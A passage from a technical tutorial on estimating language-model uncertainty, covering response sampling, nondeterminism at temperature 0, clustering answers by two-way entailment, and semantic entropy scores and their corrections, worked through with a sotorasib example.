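The method ranks possible replacements by how much the original token matters, how far the new token would shift the meaning and how probable it is under the language model. It then makes the highest-ranked replacement, deletes everything after it and has the model complete the sentence. Each further response uses the next replacement on the list.

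Because the method chooses these tokens deliberately, unlikely answers appear too often, and counting all responses equally would exaggerate the disagreement. The method therefore weights each new response by the probability of its replacement token. If "D" had a probability of 0.3 where the original response had "C", the response with "D" would get a weight of 0.3.

Aichberger and colleagues tested the method on older open models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. On CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, ten responses drawn with the method contained 74% more distinct meanings than ten drawn by ordinary sampling at its best temperature, but the average AUROC was 0.758 for both. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the method raised the average AUROC from 0.847 to 0.921. It needs token probabilities and control over individual tokens, which many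 commercial services do not offer.

### Why responses differ at temperature 0

Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, so the same prompt should always produce the same response, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes requesting 1,000 responses to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The result was 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", which are both correct.

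The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. These tiny differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first, and the rest of the text then differs.

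Fixing the random seed does not guarantee identical responses, because the seed controls only the random draws. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the remaining variation comes mainly from changes in the number of other requests on the server, which affect the batch size. Many explanations instead blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the same batch produces the same result each time. When the researchers replaced the relevant calculations with versions that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this change raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that widely available server software has begun to adopt such calculations.

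Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 percentage points on a mathematics contest and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. The contest has only 30 problems, so each changed result moves accuracy by more than 3 points. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation in both cases.

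Yuan and colleagues warn that this numerical noise can also inflate estimates of a model's uncertainty at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that it mainly affects tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. For short answers, the effect on agreement is probably small. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a token's probability changed by about three percentage points. In the sotorasib example, a change that large would alter the expected number of G12D responses by only 0.3 out of ten, much less than the normal variation between samples. In long chains of reasoning, small differences have more chances to change the outcome.

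Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 is therefore a poor substitute for sampling. If the model gives G12C a probability of 0.7 and G12D a probability of 0.3, rounding errors won't reverse their order, and testers would learn nothing about G12D from ten identical responses. Testers should also save the answer they judge, because they may not be able to generate it again.

### When the provider controls the temperature

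Providers may limit the settings a tester can use. When Gao and colleagues ran their tests, the maximum temperature was 1 for Google's PaLM models and 2 for OpenAI's GPT models. If a service fixes or hides the temperature, a tester can still measure agreement, but only under that service's conditions. The scores are not directly comparable with published results, so the tester needs to check them against marked answers from the same service.

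To test whether the service varies its responses at all, the tester could ask for a name for a cat in 20 separate conversations. If the name is always the same, the temperature may be very low or the service may be returning stored responses, and agreement on factual questions would mean little. Rewording the prompt is then the best remaining option, since it can produce different responses even at temperature 0. Repeating the test regularly can also reveal a change in the provider's settings.

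### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| All the responses come from one conversation | Later responses refer to earlier ones or copy their wording |
| The program reuses a seed, or the service returns stored text | Long responses at temperature 1 are identical to the last character |
| The temperature or top-p is too low | Almost every question has full agreement, including many the model gets wrong |
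| The temperature is too high | Responses disagree on easy questions, wander off topic or contain garbled words |
| The length limit is too short | Responses stop before they reach the answer |
| A paraphrase changes the question | Responses agree within each wording but differ between wordings, and the prompts ask for different things |
| The set of responses is too small | Repeating the procedure gives a very different split |
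| The settings change during the test | Agreement rises or falls on most questions at the same time |

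## Deciding whether two responses mean the same

Once the responses are saved, the tester groups those that give the same answer. Matching the text character by character is too strict because, in an example from Liang and colleagues, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same amount. Many methods use entailment instead. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a mutant form of KRAS", but the second does not entail the first. Two responses count as the same if each entails the other, and a group of such responses is called a meaning cluster.

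### Clustering by two-way entailment

*Semantic Uncertainty* introduced the procedure, and *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses the same rule:

1. Open a cluster with the first response.
2. Take the next response and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster. Check, in the context of the question, whether the response entails that member and whether that member entails the response.
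3. If both hold, add the response to the cluster.
4. If not, try the next cluster. If no cluster matches, open a new one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every response has a cluster.

The question matters because many responses are incomplete without it. Response 4 in the sotorasib example, "It is KRAS G12C", does not name the drug. Once the question is attached, this response and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entail each other.

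Applied to the ten sotorasib responses, the procedure runs as follows:

| Response | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (G12C) | nothing | opens cluster A |
| 2 to 6 (G12C) | 1 | join cluster A |
| 7 (G12D) | 1 | opens cluster B |
| 8 and 9 (G12D) | 1, then 7 | join cluster B |
| 10 ("a mutant form of KRAS") | 1, then 7 | opens cluster C |

The clusters have six, three and one members. The procedure took 12 comparisons, each in two directions. Comparing every response with every other would take 45, and the procedure would take that many if all ten responses had different meanings.

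Response 10 gets its own cluster because both of the other answers imply it, but it implies neither of them. A tester might want to accept entailment in one direction, since response 10 contradicts nothing, but the clusters would then depend on the order of the responses. In the order above, response 10 would join cluster A. If it had come first, each of the other nine responses would have entailed it, and all ten would have ended up in one cluster, with G12C and G12D counted as the same answer.

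### How much detail has to match

The strict rule can also separate answers that a reader would accept as the same. This happened with the question from Farquhar and colleagues about when a BSkyB television service launched. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but the year does not entail the full date, so the procedure treated them as different answers and the score came out too high.

The entailment decisions were right, so a more accurate entailment model would not have helped. The rule was stricter than the question required. Farquhar and colleagues note that the distinction between a day and a year would matter in some contexts, though probably not in this one. The tester therefore has to decide how much detail counts, and can often specify it in the prompt by asking for only the year.

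In a separate experiment on short biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser check that counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They loosened it because their NLI model missed slightly more true entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The looser check would merge the two BSkyB dates, but it would also match "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", and "a mutant form of KRAS" with both mutations.

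Another option is to cut each response down to its short answer before comparing. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a case where several responses correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added invented history and statistics. The extra details prevented two-way entailment, so the entropy was near its maximum even though almost all the responses agreed on the city. Extracting the short answer first avoids this, but it also discards the invented details, so a tester who cares about them must check them separately.

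### Three judges of sameness

The procedure needs a way to decide whether two texts mean the same. This is usually a natural language inference (NLI) model, a general language model or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text.

| Judge | What it compares | Work for ten responses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | Two texts, usually with the question attached | Up to 45 pairs, in two directions | Splits answers that differ in length or detail |
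| Language model | The question and two answers | Up to 90 queries | Varies with the model and the prompt |
| Embeddings | One number per pair, for closeness of content | Ten runs of a small model | Merges answers that differ in one fact |

An NLI model is small and needs little compute. The one in *Semantic Uncertainty* compared a pair of responses in less time than the main model took to generate a single token. The paper reports that, on 300 short generated answers labelled by hand, the NLI model's decisions were right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

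Longer answers are harder to compare. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired the shortest correct answer to each of 1,000 questions with the longest, and the average entailment probability was only 0.29. This is partly because a short answer does not entail the extra details in a long one. "Charles Darwin", for example, does not entail that he published his book in 1859. The pairs also differed in length as much as possible, so the figure overstates the problem for typical answers. But the average was just as low, 0.27, when the researchers compared full sentences like "The capital of France is Paris" with bare names like "Paris", even though the sentence adds only what the question already supplies.

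The format of the input can cause similar errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* put the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" around each text, and its NLI model then failed to find entailment even between nearly identical answers. The paper attributes this to the model's training, which did not include text in that format. Length limits are another risk, because a model cannot detect a difference that comes after the cut. In some runs, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* cut each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total.

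A language model used as a judge reads the question and both answers and replies with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in this role for their sentence-length answers because its decisions agreed well with those of human raters. The sotorasib example would take 24 queries, more than twice the 11 needed to generate the responses. *Propaganda AI* (2025) saves each decision to avoid judging the same pair twice. Its code accepts any reply that contains the word "entailment", so it would count "there is no entailment" as a match. Requiring a one-word reply and rejecting anything else is safer.

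The embedding method uses a small model called an encoder to turn each response into a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two responses is 1 if their directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The tester groups together, as having the same meaning, responses whose similarity exceeds a threshold. *HEDGE* (2025) compares NLI and embeddings on questions about images. It reports that the number of encoder runs grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of NLI comparisons grows with the square of that number.

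However, responses on similar topics can contradict each other. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and had a language model replace the key fact, for example changing "Charles Darwin" to "Alfred Wallace" as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The correct and false versions had an average similarity of 0.91. With the same encoder, correct sentences and bare names giving the same answer averaged only 0.36. A threshold low enough to merge these matching pairs would also merge the typical contradictory pair.

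### Which judge agrees best with people

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared all three judges with human decisions in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 100 responses to each of 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and a person sorted the responses by meaning. The table gives the share of pairs of responses on which each judge agreed with that person.

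| Judge | Questions with several meanings among the responses | Questions with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| NLI model without the question | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, strict threshold | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, loose threshold | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The NLI model did at least as well as the language model here, even without seeing the question. On another measure, which captures how much one grouping reveals about the other, the language model led 0.72 to 0.64 on questions with several meanings. The table doesn't establish a general ranking, because the answers needed only a word or a few words and one person made all the human judgments. It does show how sensitive the embedding results are to the threshold.

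Comparing very short answers may not require a model. *Anchor and Check* (2026) treated two answers to a question from TriviaQA or another factual question set as the same if their text was identical after minor clean-up. Replacing this with a small NLI model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. Gabriel and Wang also found almost no difference between matching short answers by text and by meaning.

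Hoche and colleagues argue that the judge limits these methods more than the formula for the score does, and they trained an encoder to judge whether responses mean the same. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,160 questions and had a language model mark them against reference answers. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct responses and one wrong one. Training moved the correct responses to a question closer together and pushed the wrong ones away. The encoder also reads the question, which raised the average AUROC of one score from 0.742 to 0.759.

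Wrong answers that agree with each other must also end up in the same cluster, although training never used such pairs. In the paper's one example, two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France had a similarity of 0.98, about the same as two sentences naming Paris.

When the researchers used this encoder instead of an NLI model to form the clusters, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of model and question set. The comparisons took about 0.03 seconds per question, down from over a second. But the researchers did not limit the length of the answers, which puts an NLI model at a disadvantage. On one question set, semantic entropy with the NLI model had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. The gain may be smaller for answers of one brief sentence, the format Farquhar and colleagues asked for.

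The threshold also affected results with the trained encoder. For the version of the score that counts responses, the AUROC rose from 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7, the highest threshold tested. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 for their main results because choosing the threshold that worked best on the test questions would have made the method look better than it is.

### Transitivity and the order of responses

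Comparing each response with only one member of a cluster takes fewer comparisons, but it assumes that sameness is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Sameness of meaning is transitive in principle, but the decisions of an NLI model or a language model may not be.

The order of the responses can change how they are clustered. Suppose three responses give a tower's height as "about 300 metres", "about 310 metres" and "about 320 metres", and a judge accepts a difference of 10 metres but rejects one of 20. If the response with 300 comes first, 310 joins it and 320 opens a new cluster. If 310 comes first, all three share a cluster. The looser check for the BSkyB dates has the same weakness, because a vague answer can match two precise answers that contradict each other.

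Small differences between programs can also change which cluster a response ends up in. If the responses come in the order 300, 320, 310, the procedure described above puts 310 with 300 and leaves it there. The loop printed in *Propaganda AI* does not skip responses that already have a cluster, so 310 would move to 320's cluster.

*HEDGE* removes the effect of order by comparing all pairs and merging any responses connected by a chain of matches. But a single wrong match can then join two large clusters. In the sotorasib example, 18 pairs contain one G12C response and one G12D response. If the judge wrongly matched 2% of such pairs, independently of each other, the chance of at least one wrong match would be about 30%. Comparing responses only with the first member of each cluster involves three of these pairs, and a wrong match there would misplace one response. *HEDGE* reduces the risk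 by blocking merges between responses that contradict each other.

A tester can find out whether order matters by shuffling the responses a few times and clustering them again. If the tester has saved the decisions for all pairs, this takes almost no extra computation. The responses that move between clusters are worth inspecting by hand.

### Graded and directed links

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision even when two responses agree only in part. Some methods instead give each pair a number. In one version McCabe and colleagues describe, a pair's link is the sum of its scores in both directions, with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Two G12C responses then have a link of 2, and a G12C and a G12D response have a link of 0. "A mutant form of KRAS" has a link of 1.5 to each of the others, because each entails it and it is neutral to each. The vague response is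 therefore close to both answers without linking them to each other.

Kernel language entropy is a score that uses such links. Hoche and colleagues found that its average AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.610 for semantic entropy based on the same NLI model. With their trained encoder, the figures were 0.756 and 0.726. The smaller gap suggests that graded links help partly by reducing the effect of the judge's mistakes. When McCabe and colleagues compared 11 measures, kernel language entropy ranked between first and third, and semantic entropy between seventh and eleventh. However, kernel language entropy gives a result that is harder to explain than a list of clusters, and it has more settings to choose.

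If the tester adds the two directions together, a link of 1.5 does not show which response is vaguer. If the tester keeps them separate, response 10 stands out because the nine others entail it and it entails none of them. It is less specific than the rest, so the tester can leave it out or count it separately instead of treating it as a rival answer.

### Longer text

Two-way entailment becomes less useful as responses get longer, because every detail has to match. Suppose a model gives the same correct answer each time and adds each of five true side facts with probability one half. Two responses would contain exactly the same side facts only about 3% of the time. Nearly every response would form its own cluster, even though none of them conflict.

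Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* that entailment works for short answers but not for longer, more complex text. Their method converts ten responses into embeddings, without clustering them, and measures how closely the embeddings' directions gather around their average. Uncertainty is lowest when all the directions are the same and rises as they spread out.

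The researchers report results comparable to semantic entropy on short factual questions and better results on 150 science questions with images. They prompted the model to answer each science question, give its reasoning and explain why the other options were wrong, so each response contained many statements. But the test may favour their method, because they used the same type of encoder to measure the spread and to mark answers right or wrong. Embeddings can also place contradictory answers close together, as in the Darwin and Wallace example.

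Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that long passages may agree only in part. They keep the entailment test but apply it to individual claims instead of whole passages.

### Auditing the clusters by hand

Published accuracy figures may not apply to a new subject or a new style of answer, so a tester should check a sample of clusters before relying on the scores. The tester is checking only whether responses mean the same, so two identical wrong answers belong in the same cluster.

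1. Write down what counts as the same answer, including how precise dates, numbers and names must be.
2. Choose questions at random, then draw one pair from within a cluster and one pair from two different clusters for each question, where such pairs exist.
3. Hide the program's decision and ask two people who know the subject to label each pair as "same", "different" or "unclear".
4. Have them discuss any pairs on which they disagree, and revise the written rule if it caused the disagreement.
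5. Calculate the share of merged pairs that should be separate and the share of separated pairs that should be merged.

Drawing pairs at random from the whole collection would give too much weight to large clusters. A question with ten matching responses has 45 merged pairs, while the sotorasib question has only 18.

The two error rates should stay separate because a combined figure can hide a useless judge. In the sotorasib example, 27 of the 45 pairs differ in meaning, so a program that put every response in its own cluster would be right about 60% of the pairs but miss every match. The errors also have opposite effects, since wrong merges hide disagreement and missed merges create the appearance of it. McCabe and colleagues warn that missed merges can raise the uncertainty score.

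*Anchor and Check* audited 200 merged pairs and found that 8% were clearly wrong. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%. Smaller audits leave more doubt. If an audit of 50 pairs finds no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Auditing merged pairs also cannot reveal missed merges, which are the more likely error when an NLI model compares answers of different lengths.

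The type of error usually suggests a remedy. If most errors occur because the program fails to merge equivalent responses when one has extra detail, the tester can ask for shorter answers or extract the short answer from each response before comparing them. If the program merges responses that give different numbers or names, a stricter threshold or a different judge may help. After any change, the tester should repeat the audit on new questions, because a fix chosen to suit the first sample will look better on that sample than on others.

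## Turning agreement into a score

After checking the clusters, the tester can reduce them to one number per question, usually semantic entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023 in *Semantic Uncertainty*.

### Semantic entropy from response probabilities

A tester who can see token probabilities calculates the score in three steps:

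1. Add up the probabilities of the different texts in each cluster.
2. Divide each cluster's total by the sum of all the totals, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares, −Σ p ln p, where p is a cluster's share.

The second step is necessary because the sample contains only some of the texts the model could have generated, so their probabilities add up to less than 1.

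Adding a text's probability once for each time it was sampled counts that probability twice, because more probable texts are sampled more often. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) lists ten responses to the question of which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Five were "Saudi Arabia", a text with a probability of 0.58. The others named Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each, with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.12. The paper adds Saudi Arabia's probability five times, which gives that answer a share of 89% and the whole set of answers an entropy of 0.52 nats.

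Adding each text's probability only once gives Saudi Arabia a 61% share, and the entropy is 1.24 nats. The six probabilities add up to 0.94, leaving 0.06 missing. Even if all of that belonged to Saudi Arabia, the true entropy would be about 1.20 nats, more than twice the figure from counting repeats.

*Semantic Uncertainty* originally used a different estimate, the average of −ln p over the clusters. This average counts each cluster once, however often the model produced that meaning, although the paper describes the estimate as unbiased. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unweighted average gives 1.34 nats, whereas weighting each cluster by its share gives 0.90. Later papers weight the clusters, so their figures are not comparable with the original ones.

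In their standard version, Farquhar and colleagues also replace each response's probability with its length-normalised score, because short texts would otherwise dominate. If "G12C" has a probability of 0.2 and a full sentence naming G12D has 0.01, the G12C cluster gets 95% of their combined probability, partly because its text is shorter.

### Counting responses instead

Discrete semantic entropy needs no probabilities. It uses each cluster's share of the responses, so the sotorasib clusters of six, three and one give:

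−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

The cluster of one contains the vague response, "Sotorasib targets a mutant form of KRAS". If the tester merges it with the G12C responses, the clusters have seven and three members and the score falls by a third, to 0.61. If the NLI model instead wrongly put one of the six G12C responses in its own cluster, the score would rise to 1.17. A difference of 0.3 nats between two questions may therefore be due only to how the program grouped one response.

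Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version detects errors about as well as the standard one. McCabe and colleagues suggest this is because the two versions give nearly identical cluster shares on average. The standard version, which uses probabilities, has an advantage when a very rare meaning appears in a small sample, because the response's low probability keeps that meaning's share small.

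Counting also makes the score coarse. Ten responses can split in only 42 ways, and the lowest score above 0 is 0.33, for a split of nine to one.

### Why ten responses underestimate the entropy

Suppose a model has ten equally likely answers to a question. The true entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The discrete score from ten responses equals that only if every answer appears exactly once, which happens in about one set in 2,800. On average, 6.5 of the ten answers appear and the score is 1.77.

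*Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) identifies two causes of this bias. The shares of the observed answers add up to 1, which leaves no probability for unseen answers, so the observed answers look more probable than they are. The unseen answers also contribute no terms to the entropy sum.

The problem can occur even when there are few possible answers. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of about 9% and is missing from 40% of sets of ten responses.

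### Correcting for unseen meanings

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate a forest's species diversity from a limited number of captured animals. The number of species caught only once gives a clue to how many they missed. If nearly every animal belongs to a different species, the next one will probably belong to a new species, but if the same few species keep turning up, they probably make up most of the population.

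The Good–Turing method turns this idea into an estimate of coverage, the total probability of the categories that have appeared:

C = 1 − f₁/n

Here n is the number of responses and f₁ is the number of clusters with one member. The sotorasib example has one such cluster among ten responses, so C is 0.9 and the next response has an estimated 10% chance of expressing a new meaning.

The Chao–Shen estimator uses this figure to correct both causes of the bias:

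H = −Σ [C p ln(C p)] / [1 − (1 − C p)ⁿ]

Multiplying each share by C lowers the probabilities of the observed meanings to make room for the unseen ones. The division compensates for the missing terms. For example, the vague answer has a probability of 0.09 after rescaling, and a meaning that rare appears in only 61% of sets of ten responses. Dividing its term by 0.61 increases the term so that it also accounts for similarly rare meanings that did not appear.

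| Cluster | Share | Rescaled share | Chance of appearing in ten responses | Contribution to the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G12C | 0.6 | 0.54 | 99.96% | 0.33 |
| G12D | 0.3 | 0.27 | 96% | 0.37 |
| Vague answer | 0.1 | 0.09 | 61% | 0.35 |

The corrected entropy is 1.06 nats, compared with 0.90 from simple counting. Other splits change by very different amounts:

| Split of ten responses | Discrete semantic entropy | Chao–Shen estimate |
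|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 7, 3 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 | Undefined |

The correction depends heavily on single-member clusters, which clustering errors often create. Merging the vague answer with the G12C responses lowers the corrected score from 1.06 to 0.62, a larger drop than in the uncorrected score. If the NLI model often misses matches, the correction increases the resulting overestimate.

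The correction also doesn't help when a model's less common answers happen not to appear. If all ten responses agree, the corrected score is 0, the same as the uncorrected one. If all ten differ in meaning, coverage is 0 and the formula is undefined.

### Errors measured against 100 responses

Nobody knows the true semantic entropy of a model's answers to a real question, so McCabe and colleagues used an approximation. They generated 100 responses to each question, calculated semantic entropy from the response probabilities and treated the result as the correct value. They compared estimates from ten responses with this value. They argue that 100 responses are enough because, well before the total reaches 100, each additional batch of ten adds little new information.

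The test covered five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 contain questions with one correct answer. BioASQ, which consists of biomedical questions, and POTATO, which the researchers created, include questions with several correct answers. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged here over the five models.

| Question set | Simple counting | Chao–Shen | Hybrid estimator |
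|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

An error of 1.79 on BioASQ means the estimate is typically off by about 1.3 nats, which is more than the whole score in the sotorasib example. The hybrid estimator had the lowest error for every combination of model and question set. The researchers treated the clusters as fixed, so the comparison does not test them.

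The hybrid estimator combines Good–Turing with a second way of estimating how many meanings the model can produce. For the first estimate, it divides the number of observed meanings by the coverage, which gives 3/0.9, or 3.3 meanings, in the sotorasib example. The second estimate comes from Lin, Trivedi and Sun, who replace clusters with a network. Each pair of responses has a link equal to the average of the two entailment probabilities, one in each direction. The number of meanings is then:

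U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

The λ values summarise how the network is connected. They are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. If the responses form separate groups, with full links inside each group, one λ per group is 0 and the rest are 1, so U equals the number of groups. Partial links give fractional values. With a perfect NLI model, the sotorasib responses would give U = 1.96, because the vague answer has half-strength links to the responses for both mutations and so hardly counts as a separate meaning.

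The hybrid method takes the larger of the two estimates, or uses U alone if all the responses have different meanings. It then divides the number of observed meanings by that estimate and uses the quotient in place of C in the Chao–Shen formula. For the sotorasib example, the estimate is 3.3 and the entropy is again 1.06.

This substitution mixes two definitions of coverage. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) defines it as the total probability of the observed categories, as the Chao–Shen formula requires. McCabe and colleagues define it as the share of possible categories that appeared. If only two of four possible meanings appeared, and those two have a total probability of 90%, coverage is 0.9 by the first definition and 0.5 by the second. When the method uses U, its low errors therefore support it more than theory does.

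The estimate can also be too high. On three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 12B's responses had two meanings, one of them very rare. Both appeared among the first ten responses, and the hybrid estimate was about ten times the reference value. The same thing happens if nine of ten responses share one meaning and the tenth has a different meaning with a true probability of 1%. The true entropy is then 0.06, but counting gives 0.33 and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.53.

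### Two newer corrections

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) replaces the Good–Turing figure with one that also works when every response is different or when no cluster has just one member. The method starts by guessing the total probability of the unseen meanings and scales down the observed shares to match. It then calculates how much probability a sample of the same size would miss, on average, if those figures were right. Its estimate is the guess that equals this average. In the sotorasib example, assuming one unseen meaning gives an estimate of 8% and an entropy of 1.05 nats.

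McCabe and Huang tested the method on 72 simulated distributions whose true entropy they knew. With ten samples and more than ten categories, it had the lowest average error for all eight types of distribution. Chao–Shen had little bias under these conditions, but its results varied widely from one set of samples to the next.

In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) take a Bayesian approach. They consider every possible set of probabilities for the meanings, weight each set by how well it fits the responses, and average the entropies. The result depends on the assumed number of meanings. For the sotorasib clusters, if every set starts with equal weight, the result is 0.91 nats with three possible meanings and 1.07 with four. Since the true number is unknown, they average over several possible numbers, using frequencies from a small set of training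 questions.

Their method also uses each response's probability as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If the model generates "Stockholm" with a probability of 0.95, that meaning must have a probability of at least 0.95, so even one response shows that the entropy is low. The method can keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more responses. It needed 59% as many responses as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC.

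### Scores that avoid fixed clusters

The simplest alternative to entropy is to count the distinct meanings. This still requires clustering the responses but ignores the cluster sizes, so ten responses score 2 whether they split nine to one or five to five. Lin and colleagues' U avoids clustering and changes gradually when the NLI model gives intermediate probabilities.

Other graph measures score individual responses. A response's degree is the total strength of its links, including a full link to itself. In the example, each G12C response has a degree of 6.5 and each G12D response has 3.5, so the G12D answers look less reliable. Eccentricity measures how far a response lies from the centre of the network. Semantic entropy instead gives one score to the whole question, so it does not indicate which answer to distrust.

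Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the graded links described in the previous section, with strengths from 0 to 2. It resembles letting heat flow through the network for a time t. Closely linked responses soon reach the same temperature and behave almost like one response, while weakly linked groups remain distinct. In the version McCabe and colleagues used, the calculation has four steps:

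1. Put the link strengths in a matrix W and each response's total link strength on the diagonal of a second matrix D.
2. Calculate L = D − W.
3. Calculate the kernel K = exp(−tL), where exp is the matrix version of the exponential function.
4. Scale K so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, then apply the entropy formula to them as if they were cluster shares.

With the default t of 0.3, the sotorasib example scores 1.26 nats if we divide K by the sum of its diagonal. The score is 2.14 when t is 0.1 and 0.48 when t is 1. A tester should therefore compare these scores only with others that use the same t, and not with semantic entropy.

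Semantic density, from Qiu and Miikkulainen, also scores individual responses. It measures how close a response is in meaning to the other sampled responses, giving more weight to more probable responses. A G12C answer would usually get a higher density than a G12D answer because more of the responses agree with it.

The directional concentration method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues turns each response into an embedding of length 1 and calculates the length of the average embedding, R. R is 1 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out. A standard formula for directional data converts R into a concentration value κ, and the uncertainty score is 1/κ.

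Differences in wording can affect this score more than differences in meaning. Suppose seven identical sentences name one scientist and three identical sentences name another. If the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.91, the average that Hoche and colleagues found for contradictory pairs, R is 0.98. Ten paraphrases of a single answer, each pair with a similarity of 0.85, give an R of 0.93. The paraphrases would score as more uncertain, although only the first set contains a contradiction.

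*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) combines NLI and embeddings in a single network and lets each response belong partly to several groups. This removes the effect of response order, but the method has more settings than the others.

| Score | Token probabilities needed | Choices beyond sampling and the NLI model |
|---|---|---|
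| Number of clusters | No | None |
| U (Lin and colleagues) | No | None |
| Kernel language entropy | No | Type of kernel, time t |
| Semantic density | Yes | Measure of closeness in meaning |
| Directional concentration | No | Embedding model, which replaces the NLI model |
| Soft communities | No | Embedding model, balance between embeddings and NLI, number of groups, sharpness of membership, order of the entropy |

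### Adjusting unstable probabilities

Vipulanandan and colleagues keep fixed clusters but question the response probabilities. They argue that a score should take into account how much a probability would change if the model changed slightly. They also replace the usual entropy with quadratic Rényi entropy:

H₂ = −ln Σ p²

The sum is the chance that two responses drawn at random have the same meaning. For the sotorasib clusters it is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so H₂ is 0.78 nats. Squaring makes rare meanings count for less, and H₂ is never higher than ordinary entropy.

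The researchers estimate how unstable each probability is using equations from quantum mechanics that describe how a system responds to a small disturbance. The calculation runs on ordinary computers. They then adjust the probabilities to raise the entropy, with a penalty for moving away from the original values. The penalty is smaller for unstable probabilities, so these move further. A setting called λ, unrelated to the eigenvalues above, controls the size of the penalty.

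In the oil question, the adjustment lowers Saudi Arabia's share from 89% to 86% and raises the others. Converted to nats, the paper's figures are 0.52 for ordinary semantic entropy and 0.30 for the adjusted Rényi entropy. Without the adjustment, the Rényi entropy would be 0.23, so the reduction comes entirely from changing the formula, and the adjustment partly reverses it. The paper instead attributes the reduction to accounting for instability.

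The researchers ran 116 experiments with eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They varied the length of the responses and used models stored at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. The adjusted score generally had a higher AUROC than naive entropy, both versions of semantic entropy, a trained classifier and asking the model whether its answer was true. Its lead held at all three levels of precision. But the researchers mainly reported how often each method won rather than by how much, and they did not compare their score with kernel language entropy or Lin and colleagues' measures.

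### Which scores find the most errors

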